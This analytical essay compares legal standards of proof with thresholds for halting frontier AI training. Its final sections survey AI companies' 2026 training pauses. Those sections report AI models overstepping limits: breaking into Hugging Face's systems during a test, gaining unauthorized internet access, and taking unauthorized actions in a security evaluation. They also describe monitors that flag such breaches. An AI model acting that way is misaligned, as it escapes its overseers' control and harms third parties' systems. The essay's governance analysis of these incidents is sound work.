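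But two features of this arrangement would suit a halt agreement badly. Under the 2007 judgment, a state breaches the duty only if genocide actually occurs, so a government that ignores a 25% risk has not broken the rule if no genocide follows. The Court also awarded no compensation for Serbia's failure, because Bosnia had not shown with enough certainty that Serbia could have prevented the massacre by acting. A rule that can be enforced only after a disaster gives a developer some reason to be careful, but it does not stop a training run.

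Some of this law has since changed. According to EJIL: Talk!, the Myanmar judgment clearly departs from the Court's earlier cases only on the duty to prevent genocide. The judges found that Myanmar had committed genocide and had also breached the duty to prevent it by doing nothing to hold back civilians who joined the attacks.

### Provisional measures

The Gambia brought its case in November 2019 and waited seven years for judgment. Because cases take so long, the Court can issue binding orders, called provisional measures, to protect the parties' rights in the meantime. A state that asks for them must show that the Court probably has jurisdiction, that the rights it claims are plausible, and that the measures would protect those rights. It must also show a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm before the final decision.

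"Plausible" is a low standard. Judge Christopher Greenwood described it in 2011 as "something more than assertion but less than proof". The Court treats the risk as imminent if the harmful acts could happen at any moment before the final judgment, without asking whether they are more likely than not.

Myanmar tried to raise this standard by arguing that allegations of genocide were so serious that the Court had to look for genocidal intent before it could order anything. The judges disagreed, saying that provisional measures are meant to protect rights until the final decision, and that the exceptional gravity of the allegations did not require them to establish intent at that stage. They ordered the measures unanimously in January 2020, as the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) records. The same accusation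 therefore needed "fully conclusive" evidence for a verdict but only plausibility for a protective order.

Error costs explain the difference well. The Court ordered Myanmar to prevent genocidal acts, restrain its armed forces, preserve evidence and report back. If the allegations had been false, Myanmar would have lost little, because the Convention already prohibited genocide, and preserving evidence and reporting were a modest burden. If they were true, refusing the order could have led to deaths. If a needless order is one-twentieth as bad as a wrongful refusal, the order is justified once the probability that the allegations are true exceeds 1/21, or just under 5%.

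This reasoning is clearest in death-penalty cases. In March 1999, Germany asked the Court to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen whom the authorities had not told of his right to contact his consulate. A needless stay would delay an execution, but wrongly refusing one would make the case pointless for LaGrand. The judges ordered a stay within about a day, without a hearing, and Arizona executed him despite the order.

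Plausibility still requires some evidence. In 2017, Ukraine asked for measures against Russia under a treaty on the financing of terrorism. The treaty covers only people who provide money intending or knowing that it will be used for terrorism. The Court refused because Ukraine had not offered enough evidence to make that intention or knowledge plausible. It did order measures under a second treaty, on racial discrimination.

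A provisional order can also harm the accused state's reputation. In her thesis, Bills notes that news media reported the first order in South Africa's case against Israel over Gaza as a "ruling" on genocidal acts, although the judges had assessed the facts only provisionally. The public may miss the difference between "plausible" and "proved", which makes a needless order somewhat more harmful than its legal effects alone would suggest.

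### Evidence for self-defence

The Court has set a high standard of proof for self-defence, even though a state that uses force to defend itself cannot wait for a court, and waiting for more evidence may mean suffering another attack. The case headings in Bills give some idea of the terms used: "clear and convincing" evidence for Nicaragua's case against the United States, "conclusive" for Oil Platforms and "convincing" for Congo's case against Uganda.

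The Oil Platforms case concerned two American attacks on Iranian platforms in the Persian Gulf. The first came three days after a missile hit a tanker under the American flag in October 1987, and the second came four days after a mine damaged an American warship in April 1988. The Court required the United States to prove that Iran was responsible for the missile and the mine. For the second incident, the United States showed that other mines in the same area had serial numbers matching Iranian ones. The Court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and ruled that the United States had not proved Iran's responsibility.

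The high standard is easier to understand when the harm from waiting is compared with the harm from a mistaken attack. The missile and the mine had already struck, and neither had come from the platforms. The judges noted that the United States had not previously complained to Iran about military activity on the platforms. Checking the evidence for another month would probably have made little difference to American safety, while a mistaken attack would have destroyed another country's property and risked a wider war.

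An attack that has not yet happened is a harder case. In both the Nicaragua and the Congo cases, the Court declined to say whether a state may use force against an imminent attack, so it has never said how much proof that would take. The American missile strike on the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan in August 1998 shows the danger of a low standard. The United States justified the strike as self-defence, partly because a soil sample from near the plant appeared to contain an ingredient of nerve gas. After doubts arose about the sample and the factory's links to terrorism, many experts became convinced that the plant had only made medicines. A needless use of force can kill people and cannot be undone, so even when missing a threat would be terrible, the threshold of proof falls less than the size of the threat suggests.

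### Which of these decisions a halt trigger resembles

A halt trigger is most like a provisional measure, because it is meant to prevent harm and preserves the existing situation during further investigation. A trigger finding also does not have to accuse anyone, since a developer whose model unexpectedly acquires a dangerous capability may have followed every rule.

| | Judgment on genocide | Provisional measures | Halt trigger |
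|---|---|---|---|
| **Question** | What did the state do? | Could irreparable harm occur before judgment? | Does the model have the dangerous capability? |
| **Consequence** | Blame and reparations | Temporary duties | Training stops |
| **Main cost of acting wrongly** | Undeserved stigma | Usually small | Lost time and money |
| **When the decision ends** | Almost never | At the final judgment | Often no date set |

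The last two rows are where the likeness is weakest. Most provisional measures are cheap because they repeat obligations that the state already has. An order to stop training imposes a new burden on a developer that may have done nothing wrong. It is closer to the Court's order of March 2022 that Russia suspend its military operations in Ukraine, which required a state to stop something it was actively doing. (Russia did not comply, and a halt agreement without means of enforcement could fail in the same way.)

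The other difference is that a final judgment eventually replaces a provisional measure, even if that takes seven years. Under the MIRI draft treaty, a paused run stays paused until the technical body considers it safe, and no later hearing applies a higher standard of proof. A low standard is easier to justify if the pause must end on a fixed date unless stronger evidence supports it. Evaluators can gather that evidence by a deadline more easily than judges can, because they can keep a copy of the paused model and test it again, while judges have to reconstruct past events from witnesses and documents that grow scarcer over time.

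The "fully conclusive" standard suits accusations. If one government accused another of secretly training a prohibited model, the charge would resemble those in the Court's gravest cases, and it would make sense to require strong proof before condemning or penalizing the accused government. Inspectors could still pause the suspected run on weaker evidence, as the Court did when it ordered protection for the Rohingya almost seven years before it ruled on genocide.

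Military enforcement has more in common with self-defence. The MIRI draft would permit sabotage or an attack on a project if there were "credible evidence" of dangerous activity. The matching serial numbers in Oil Platforms were surely credible evidence, but the judges did not think they were enough.

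## How much proof does the law ask for before acting against future harm?

Courts and governments often restrict people to prevent future harm. They detain offenders who seem likely to attack someone, confine psychiatric patients, take children into care and deport suspected terrorists. These decisions resemble a training halt more than provisional measures do, because they can take years from someone who would never have caused harm. Detaining someone needlessly corresponds to a needless halt, and freeing someone who then commits a violent crime corresponds to a missed capability.

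### A threshold for preventive detention

Jellema imagines a law that lets a court send repeat violent offenders to a treatment centre for up to two years. The court may do so only if serious harm to others is "likely", by which Jellema means a probability of about 50%. He then asks whether the four-outcome formula supports that figure.

In his first set of utilities, leaving a harmless person free gets 0 and leaving a dangerous person free gets −1. Detaining a harmless person gets −0.1, because the psychologist John Monahan had suggested in 1977 that missing a dangerous person was ten times worse than committing a harmless one. Detaining a dangerous person also has a negative utility, −0.05, because the detainee loses liberty and perhaps a career, and the public pays for the centre. The prevented crime doesn't count as a benefit, because the −1 for failing to prevent it already covers it.

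Detention is 0.1 worse than freedom if the person is harmless and 0.95 better if the person is dangerous. The threshold probability of danger is then 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.95), or roughly 10%.

Jellema thinks this standard is far too low. A court could detain people on the slightest suggestion of another crime, and about nine in ten of those who barely met the standard would not have committed one. He therefore reconsidered the ten-to-one ratio, which came from Monahan's comparison of ten harmless people confined for three days with one person who goes free and kills someone in that time. But the imaginary law allows detention for two years, and many violent crimes are much less serious than murder. Jellema changed the utility of a needless detention to −0.7 and kept the utility of a justified detention at half that.

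| Outcome | First utilities | Revised utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless person stays free | 0 | 0 |
| Dangerous person stays free | −1 | −1 |
| Harmless person goes to the centre | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Dangerous person goes to the centre | −0.05 | −0.35 |
| **Threshold** | **about 10%** | **about 52%** |

With the revised figures, the two-error formula would give only 41%. The other 11 points come from counting a justified detention as a harm. A preventive rule has to count it this way because the detainees have not committed the crime the court fears and cannot deserve to lose their liberty for it. A halt is similar in one respect, since a developer loses about as much time and money from a justified halt as from a needless one.

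### Adjusting the inputs until the answer looks right

Jellema checks the utilities against the threshold and revises until both seem acceptable, a method philosophers call reflective equilibrium. His reason for revising the utilities would persuade someone who had never seen the 10% result, because two years is more than 200 times as long as three days, so a ratio based on three days was the wrong one to use. The revision still looks circular, since he announced a standard of about 50% before he calculated anything and then revised the utilities until they produced it.

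That reason supports a higher threshold, but not 52% specifically. If the utilities were −0.4 for a needless detention and −0.2 for a justified one, a needless detention would still be four times as bad as he first assumed, but the threshold would be 33%. People also tend to check their inputs only when they dislike the answer. If the first calculation had given 50%, Jellema might not have questioned the ratio.

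One safeguard is to apply the revised utilities to another case. Suppose the court fears a killing, and a killing is ten times as bad as the typical violent crime, to which Jellema gave a utility of −1. With his other revised utilities unchanged, the threshold is 0.7 / (0.7 + 9.65), or about 7%. Anyone who accepts the revised figures must either support detaining suspected future killers for two years on a 7% probability or explain what the utilities leave out. Jellema does accept that the threshold should vary with the case. His own examples range from 9%, for a few days' confinement to prevent a murder, to 91%, for two years' detention to prevent an assault that leaves the victim mostly unhurt.

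The method is therefore useful for finding mistakes only when people have judgments firm enough to test the result against. Most people have some view on whether the state should lock up a man with a 10% chance of attacking someone, but hardly anyone has a comparable view on halting AI training, so a surprising threshold for a halt would be weaker evidence that the utilities were wrong.

### Disagreement about the values

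Surveys have not produced an agreed set of utilities. In *Constraints on Restraints*, Scurich and John asked psychiatrists and former psychiatric patients about the full-body mechanical restraints hospitals use to immobilise patients. Each person first said which error was worse, restraining a patient who would not have been violent or failing to restrain one who would have been. They then said how many of the less serious errors they would accept to avoid one of the more serious ones.

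All the former patients thought needless restraint was worse than failing to restrain a violent patient, and their median answer was that one needless restraint was as bad as 141 failures. Most of the doctors thought failure to restrain was worse, and their median answer was that one failure was as bad as seven needless restraints. Under the two-error formula, the former patients' ratio implies a threshold above 99%. The doctors' ratio implies a threshold of about 13%, which Scurich and John give as roughly 15%.

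Only 22 people, recruited through an institute's contacts, returned usable answers, so the exact medians mean little. But the two ratios differ by a factor of nearly 1,000, and a larger sample would probably not close that gap. Scurich and John suggest that patients bear most of the harm from restraints while doctors mainly benefit from them. None of the doctors had ever been in restraints, and earlier research had found that staff who tried being restrained used restraints less.

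Scurich and John also combined the two groups' answers. Weighting the groups equally gives a threshold of 82%, but a seven-to-three weighting of doctors to patients gives 53%, and nine to one gives 22%. The threshold therefore depends on the weights, which the survey cannot determine. A halt agreement would involve a similar split, because a needless halt would mainly harm the developer and a missed capability would mainly harm everyone else.

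Judges disagree too, although they are used to weighing both sides. Jellema reports that Monahan and Eric Silver asked judges in 2003 how likely violence had to be before they would order a short psychiatric commitment. The answers ranged from 1% to 56%.

A legislature can avoid this disagreement by writing "likely" or "dangerous" into the statute, but somebody still has to choose a threshold. Jellema cites an experiment in which jury instructions with the words "very likely" led to essentially the same verdicts as instructions with "extremely likely". The choice may also pass to whoever designs the test. The developers of the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, a program for predicting reoffending, set it to err towards overstating risk because they considered understating it the more serious mistake. Courts almost always intervene when an offender is labelled "high risk", and a judge who sees only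 the label may not know that the test's designers have already weighed the errors.

The legal scholar Christopher Slobogin wants experts to report more neutrally, by saying that the offender's score matches those of a group in earlier research and giving the percentage of that group who offended. AI evaluators could in principle report how often models with similar scores turned out to have the capability, but they have far fewer models to compare than criminologists have offenders.

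### Proof of a probability

In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires at least clear and convincing evidence to commit someone indefinitely to a state psychiatric hospital. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that the balance of probabilities would divide the risk of a mistake about equally between the patient and the state, even though a needless commitment harms the patient much more than a wrongful refusal harms the state.

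Burger did not require proof beyond reasonable doubt because commitment is not a punishment, doctors and relatives have chances to correct a mistaken commitment, and a seriously ill person who goes free without treatment also suffers. He also doubted that a state could ever prove to the criminal standard that someone was both mentally ill and likely to be dangerous, because psychiatric diagnosis was so uncertain. The same concern applies to capability evaluations. If no available test could meet the standard in a halt agreement, the agreement would never stop a training run.

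The "clear and convincing evidence" standard sets how sure the court must be, but not how dangerous the patient must be. Monahan and the law professor David Wexler pointed out in 1978 that some commitment statutes set both, for example by requiring a court to find "beyond a reasonable doubt" that someone was "likely" to do substantial harm. Jellema describes more than one way to read this two-tier standard.

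Monahan and Wexler apply the standard of proof to the facts that place a person in a risk group, such as age, diagnosis and criminal record. If slightly more than half the people in the group become violent, the state only has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the patient belongs to it. Another legal scholar, Fredrick Vars, applies the standard to the prediction, which has a margin of error. He takes "beyond reasonable doubt" to mean 90% confidence and "likely" to mean a risk above 50%. For the assessment method he studied, a court could be 90% confident that the true risk exceeded 50% only when the predicted risk was at least 65%. Slobogin instead multiplies the two percentages. By his calculation, proving a 51% risk to 90% certainty means showing that roughly 45% of the people in the offender's category will commit a violent act. The same statutory phrase can therefore require a predicted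 risk of about 45%, just over 50% or 65%.

Slobogin calls the two-tier standard a possible "sleight of hand" because it seems to demand strong proof that a person will offend, but actually demands strong proof of only a moderate risk. He is right on Monahan and Wexler's reading, because nearly half the people a court confined "beyond a reasonable doubt" could be harmless. Vars's reading is more protective because it raises the required risk by 15 percentage points, but about a third of the people who barely met it would still not have offended. The wording would mislead fewer people if the statute gave a number for each tier.

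A more serious problem for a halt agreement is that Vars's rule requires a higher predicted risk when the test is less accurate. If the margin of error were twice as wide, 90% confidence would require a predicted risk of about 80%. This protects patients from being detained on a weak forecast, but in a halt agreement it would make the models that developers had tested least reliably the hardest to stop. Jellema notes a related objection, that uncertainty about a risk is as much a reason to revise the estimate upwards as downwards.

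Drafters could reverse the rule and let training continue only if evaluators were 90% confident that the risk was below some limit. With the limit at 50% and the same margin of error as in Vars's example, a run could continue only if the predicted risk was 35% or less. Poor tests would then count against the developer, who is usually best able to improve them.

### Improbable claims and grave claims

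English judges have spent years separating the idea that serious allegations are less likely to be true from the idea that mistakes about them do more damage. In a leading case, the Home Secretary refused to let a Pakistani minister of religion stay in Britain on the ground that he supported terrorism in the Indian subcontinent. The Special Immigration Appeals Commission, a court for national security cases, asked whether the government had shown "to a high civil balance of probabilities" that he endangered national security. It found none of the allegations about recruiting, fund-raising and militant training proved, and ruled in his favour. Slynn, Steyn and colleagues (2001), sitting in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v. Rehman* that the Commission had applied the wrong test.

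Lord Hoffmann, who also sat in the case, replied that the civil standard always means more likely than not, even though a "high civil balance" sounds like a standard between the civil and criminal ones. Some claims are less probable to begin with, so they need better evidence to meet that standard. He remarked that it would take better evidence to persuade someone that an animal walking in Regent's Park, in London, was a lioness than that it was an Alsatian dog.

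Suppose one in ten animals in the park is an Alsatian and one in 100,000 is a lioness. To conclude that an animal is more likely than not an Alsatian, we need evidence that is more than nine times as probable when the animal is an Alsatian as when it is not. For a lioness, the evidence must be more than 99,999 times as probable. The standard of proof is 50% in both cases, but the lioness requires stronger evidence because her base rate is lower.

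A lioness in a park is improbable, so a keeper needs strong evidence to believe that one is there, but the danger reduces how much evidence the keeper needs before clearing the park. If leaving people in the park with a lioness is 1,000 times as bad as clearing it needlessly, the keeper should act once the probability passes 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. The evidence then needs to be only about 100 times as probable with a lioness as without one.

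Judges kept confusing the two, and the House of Lords returned to the subject in *In re B (Children)*, a 2008 case about taking children into care. Baroness Hale wrote that the standard was "the simple balance of probabilities, neither more nor less", however serious the allegation or the consequences. She saw "no logical or necessary connection between seriousness and probability". Murder is rare, for example, but it is not improbable when the police find a body with its throat cut and no weapon nearby. Drug abuse by parents can seriously harm children, and it is all too common.

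The same reasoning applies to dangerous AI capabilities. An evaluator should ask for stronger evidence of such a capability in a small model than in the successor to a model that almost passed the same test, because the small model is much less likely to have it. The capability's potential to kill many people does not make it less likely to exist.

Hale's rule also prevents the seriousness of a possible harm from lowering the standard of proof, although the park keeper's reasoning would allow it. The rule may do little damage in children's cases, because leaving a child with an abuser and taking a child from innocent parents are both terrible. When two errors are about equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

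### Facts and risks

The judge in the children's case could not decide whether a man had sexually abused his stepdaughter, which bore on whether his two younger children were safe with him. The appeal would have reduced the standard of proof for such facts to a "real possibility", according to Garden Court Chambers' *Garden Court successful in House of Lords on the standard of proof* (2008), a note from the barristers who opposed it. The Lords rejected the appeal. Family Law's *Standard of proof in care proceedings is balance of probabilities* (2008) reported their ruling that only a proven past event can establish a likelihood of future harm. But once a court has found such an event, a real possibility of future harm is enough.

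This rule discards information. Lord Hoffmann compared it to a binary system with only the values 0 and 1, so a judge must treat an unproven event as something that did not happen. Suppose that a man who had abused one child would have a 40% chance of abusing another, and that an innocent man would pose no risk. If the judge thinks it 45% likely that the abuse happened, the risk to the other children is 18%, but the court must treat it as zero. At 55%, the risk is 22%, but the court must treat it as 40%.

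Lord Browne-Wilkinson had objected to the rule in an earlier case, with an example from the Second World War. Officials in 1940 receive five unconfirmed sightings of aircraft that might be enemy bombers. They cannot say that any one sighting is probably correct, but they would be right to sound the alarm. If each report had a 10% chance of being correct and the observers' mistakes were unrelated, the chance that at least one was correct would be 41%. A court that discarded every report below 50% would put the danger at zero. Several inconclusive capability tests could together indicate a danger in the same way, though less strongly if they shared a fault, such as poor prompting.

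National security law follows Browne-Wilkinson's approach. In the Oldham minister's case, Lord Slynn wrote that the government could take precautionary action without waiting for someone to do direct harm. It needed material showing a "real possibility" of harm to national security. But if it relied on specific past acts, he thought fairness required it to prove them on the balance of probabilities. Lord Hoffmann disagreed. He thought the question was the extent of a future risk, and that the concept of a standard of proof was "not particularly helpful" in answering it.

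The UK Supreme Court, which replaced the House of Lords as the highest court, has since preferred Hoffmann's view. It explained why most fully in the case of a British woman who had lived in Syria from 2014 to 2017, in territory held by the terrorist group ISIL. The Home Secretary took away her citizenship, believing that she supported the group. She replied that her husband was violent and controlling and that she had never shared ISIL's ideology. The Commission accepted that he had abused her but upheld the decision. On appeal, her lawyers argued that the Commission should have decided on the balance of probabilities whether she had aligned herself with ISIL.

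Lord Reed (2025), in *U3 v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, rejected this argument for a unanimous court. He reasoned that a risk is a possibility, so evidence can establish a risk without showing that anything is more likely than not. How a government should respond depends on how large the risk is, what else could reduce it and how grave the consequences would be. Even a finding by the Commission that the woman had more than a 50% chance of never having been to Syria would not, by itself, have made the decision irrational. But if there had been "no real possibility" that she had been there, and the decision depended on it, her appeal would have succeeded. He noted that an error of judgment "could have catastrophic consequences".

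This comes close to the decision-theoretic argument for a lower threshold, but the case is of limited use to a drafter. Reed gave no number, and "real possibility" could mean 5% or 40%. The court was also reviewing a choice that Parliament had given to a minister, who has intelligence advice and answers to voters. It asked whether the evidence provided a rational basis for that choice, which is much easier to show than that the choice was right. An international body that paused a training run would have a weaker claim to such deference, because voters could not remove it.

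Parole decisions are less deferential because the Parole Board makes them itself. In *R (on the application of Pearce and another) v Parole Board*, Hodge and Hughes (2023) held that the Board could weigh the possibility that unproven allegations were true. Under the Board's guidance, members should consider how credible the source is and whether other evidence supports the allegation, and should disregard a bare allegation with no factual basis.

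The law on parole also reverses the burden of proof. The Board may release a prisoner serving a life sentence only if it is satisfied that confinement is "no longer necessary for the protection of the public", and the MIRI draft has a similar rule for paused runs. But Hodge and Hughes describe an exception for an older type of sentence, which judges could impose without finding that the offender posed a risk of serious harm. The Board may keep those prisoners in custody only if it is satisfied that confinement is still necessary. By that logic, a developer should have to prove safety after a well-supported trigger finding, but inspectors should have to justify continuing a pause if they ordered it on no more than a real possibility of harm.

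### Which trigger questions are forecasts

Halt triggers mix questions about what is already true with questions about what will happen. An English court would probably treat them differently.

| Trigger question | Kind of question | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Did the run use more than 10^24 operations? | Past fact | Balance of probabilities |
| Can the model, as it stands, guide a novice through making a biological weapon? | Present fact | Depends on whether the trigger names the capability or the risk |
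| Will the model gain that ability before training ends? | Forecast | Assessment of risk |
| Will somebody misuse or steal the model? | Forecast | Assessment of risk |
| Does the model pose an "unacceptable risk"? | Forecast and value judgment | Assessment of risk, with some deference to the responsible body |

The question about the novice is the hardest to classify. The model either has the ability or lacks it, so this is a question of fact, even though evaluators have to infer the answer from tests. If a treaty required a halt when a model "has" the capability, a court would probably treat this as a fact that must be proved. The model with a 30% chance of having it would then count as lacking it, and training would continue. If the treaty required a halt when there was "a real possibility" that the model had the capability, the same 30% would probably be enough. Drafters who don't specify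 a standard of proof may therefore set one unintentionally by how they word the condition for a halt.

Drafters also need to match the threshold to the event whose probability inspectors estimate. Suppose that a needless halt causes a loss of 10 units and a catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000, and that a model with the capability has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if the run continues. Missing the capability then has an expected loss of 100, so inspectors should halt the run once the probability of the capability exceeds 10/110, or about 9%. This is equivalent to a threshold of about 0.9% for the probability of a catastrophe. An inspector who estimated a 3% chance of catastrophe and compared it with the 9% threshold would let the run continue, even though a 3% chance of catastrophe implies a 30% chance of the capability.

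Another advantage of a finding about a present capability is that evaluators can retest paused models and learn how often the findings that triggered a pause were wrong. Retesting can't show whether a halted model would have caused a catastrophe, just as nobody can find out whether a particular detainee would have attacked someone.

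## What evidence have AI developers paused on?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both stopped some of their training in 2026 for safety reasons. They usually did so after a model had acted without authorization. In the main exception, test results suggested that Astra, an OpenAI model still in development, had a dangerous capability.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a company policy that ranks dangerous capabilities as High or Critical, contains the rules for such a case. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system given only a general goal. OpenAI must have safeguards for a Critical model during development, even if it never releases the model.

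### The Astra case

OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it "cannot rule out" that Astra was Critical. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal evaluations and some expert assessments. It called the evaluations preliminary and published no scores. OpenAI then paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access.

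On 18 August, OpenAI described a wider slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It cited "preliminary evidence" that Astra might be Critical and a July incident in which other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and much of the work on Astra were still on hold.

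By 1 September OpenAI had much better evidence, which it summarised in *Path to Astra* (2026), and now believed that Astra was Critical. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High, and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported before. Experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it succeeded against both.

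The second test guarded against the memorisation problem that the Carnegie primer described. OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to a positive finding, so a pause with a one-month deadline would have been long enough here. Cyberattacks are unusually easy to test, though, because an attack on a test system either works or fails. A randomised trial of whether novices can build a biological weapon would take much longer.

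Even the September finding involved some judgment. The Critical level refers to "many" well-defended systems, while OpenAI published results from a handful of programs and gave no probability that Astra met the definition.

OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. It held the run back while the capability was in doubt and restarted it when the capability was close to certain, so the capability alone does not explain the decision. The company was also asking whether its safeguards were adequate, and by the time of the restart it had put new security requirements in place.

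A rule of this kind needs a standard of proof for the safeguards as well as for the capability, and OpenAI used two very different ones. It paused because it could not rule out the capability, but it released Astra because it "believed" that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. Its evidence included a test of attempts to get around the models' restrictions, in which Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. It is hard to know whether 91.5% is enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study by the nonprofit SaferAI, found that none of twelve companies had set a measurable pass mark for such safeguards. OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

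OpenAI's posts do not name the people who made these decisions. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, company leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had always said it would act if it felt capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

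It is also unclear how much of the slowdown the capability finding caused. In August OpenAI gave the finding and the Hugging Face incident as joint reasons, but in September it linked the two-week pause only to the incident. Only the narrow pause of 7 August clearly rested on capability evidence alone.

### "Cannot rule out" as a standard of proof

OpenAI can't have meant "cannot rule out" literally, because it had rated Sol below Critical without being able to prove the rating correct beyond all doubt. Read literally, the phrase would justify a halt at any probability above zero, which would stop every run.

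The phrase must therefore stand for some level of confidence that OpenAI has not stated. If evaluators must be 95% sure that a model lacks a capability before ruling it out, they cannot rule it out when its probability is above 5%. If they need to be only 80% sure, they cannot rule it out when its probability is above 20%. A 30% chance that the model has the capability would require a stop under either standard.

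A rule that halts a run unless the developer is 91% sure that the capability is absent is the same as a rule that halts it once the capability is more than 9% likely. Moving the burden of proof doesn't change this arithmetic if both sides have the same evidence, but it does change who has an incentive to produce evidence. A developer that is allowed to continue when the evidence is thin has little reason to test thoroughly, whereas one that must rule out the capability needs good tests to continue.

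How strong the evidence must be depends on how likely the capability seemed beforehand. If evaluators start with a 20% probability that a model has the capability and have to get down to 5%, they need results that are at least 4.75 times as probable when the capability is absent as when it is present. If they start at 50%, they need results that are at least 19 times as probable. Ruling out a capability therefore gets harder as models approach it, even if the tests stay equally good.

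A poor test also makes it harder to rule out a capability. Suppose testers prompt a model so badly that it is only twice as likely to score low if it lacks the capability as if it has it. A low score would then reduce a 20% probability that the model has the capability only to about 11%, which is still too high to rule it out. A developer that says it cannot rule out a capability can therefore mean either that the model did alarmingly well or that nobody tested it properly, though OpenAI made clear that Astra had done well.

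In its post of 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it had "determined that Astra may have" Critical cyber capabilities. This is a firm finding that the capabilities are possible, which resembles the two-tier standards in psychiatric commitment law. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty requires much more for a pause, namely a finding that the model does pose an unacceptable risk.

Anthropic had reasoned in a similar way in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled this out for earlier models. It had not determined that Opus 4 could give such help, but it could no longer clearly rule it out, so it activated the safeguards as a precaution. They included stronger protection against theft of the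 model and filters against dangerous requests about weapons. Anthropic did not apply them to Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, so its version of the standard did not require them for every new model.

That case led to something much milder than a halt, because customers could use Opus 4 from the first day. OpenAI's 7 August pause was also limited, since Astra work that met the new controls could continue. Neither company has shown that it would stop a model's training entirely on evidence this weak.

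OpenAI applies an even stricter version of the standard to individual tasks. An automated system watches models during training and testing, and pages staff if it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If "conclusively" means 99% sure, they should pause if there is more than a 1% chance that the alarm is real. That is reasonable when a needless pause interrupts one task for a few hours, but it would be a very demanding rule for an entire training run.

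### Pauses after incidents

On 20 September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. A research model had gained limited access to the internet (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety pressures*, 2026). Training restarted 11 days later, on 1 October, according to the dates in Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). By then the company had tightened its security and barred internet access while training its most advanced models.

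Anthropic also paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents reported in late July. In one, a Claude model took unauthorized actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported the pause in early September. In mid-August, Anthropic was still saying that its most capable models would not need a pause if developers followed the safeguards in its published report.

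| Announced in 2026 | What stopped | Stated reason | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August, OpenAI | Astra work without the stricter security controls | Critical capability not ruled out | Until each activity met the controls |
| 18 August, OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence about Astra | Two weeks |
| 18 August, OpenAI | Largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until 28 August |
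| Around 1 September, Anthropic | Training of unreleased models | Two incidents | Several weeks |
| September, OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | Unauthorized internet access | 11 days |
| 30 November, Anthropic | Start of training for its next model | Precaution | At least six weeks |

Incidents are easier to prove than capabilities. If a company's records show that a model connected to the internet, the company does not have to estimate the probability that this happened, and the evidence would meet even the criminal standard of proof. The doubt is about what the incident means. A model may get out of a test environment because it is very capable or because the environment was badly secured, and these call for different responses. OpenAI responded to the September incident mostly by improving security.

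Waiting for incidents has the same weakness as the duty to prevent genocide, which a state breaches only if genocide occurs. The September incident gave warning with fairly little harm, but the first incident involving a biological weapon might be the catastrophe that the halt trigger was meant to prevent.

Anthropic decided on its latest delay without evidence from an incident or a capability finding. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the first stage of training for its next model would begin in January instead of November. The main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. A fixed waiting period requires no proof of danger because it applies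 to every such model, but two weeks may be too short to find a well-hidden danger.

### What the companies' frameworks promise

Many developers have published a policy on when they would stop. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation group METR, lists conditions for halting development among the features these policies share. The SaferAI study scored how clear and binding the conditions were, from 0% to 100%. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored highest, at 50% each. The other eight companies, including Google DeepMind, scored 25% or less.

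The four companies with the same score had made different promises. OpenAI would "halt further development" at the Critical level but did not say whether it would withdraw a model already in use. Anthropic would pause the training of more capable models and, as a last resort, withdraw released ones. Meta would stop if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it could continue if a competitor had a similar model. xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut down a system whose risks were "material and unjustifiable".

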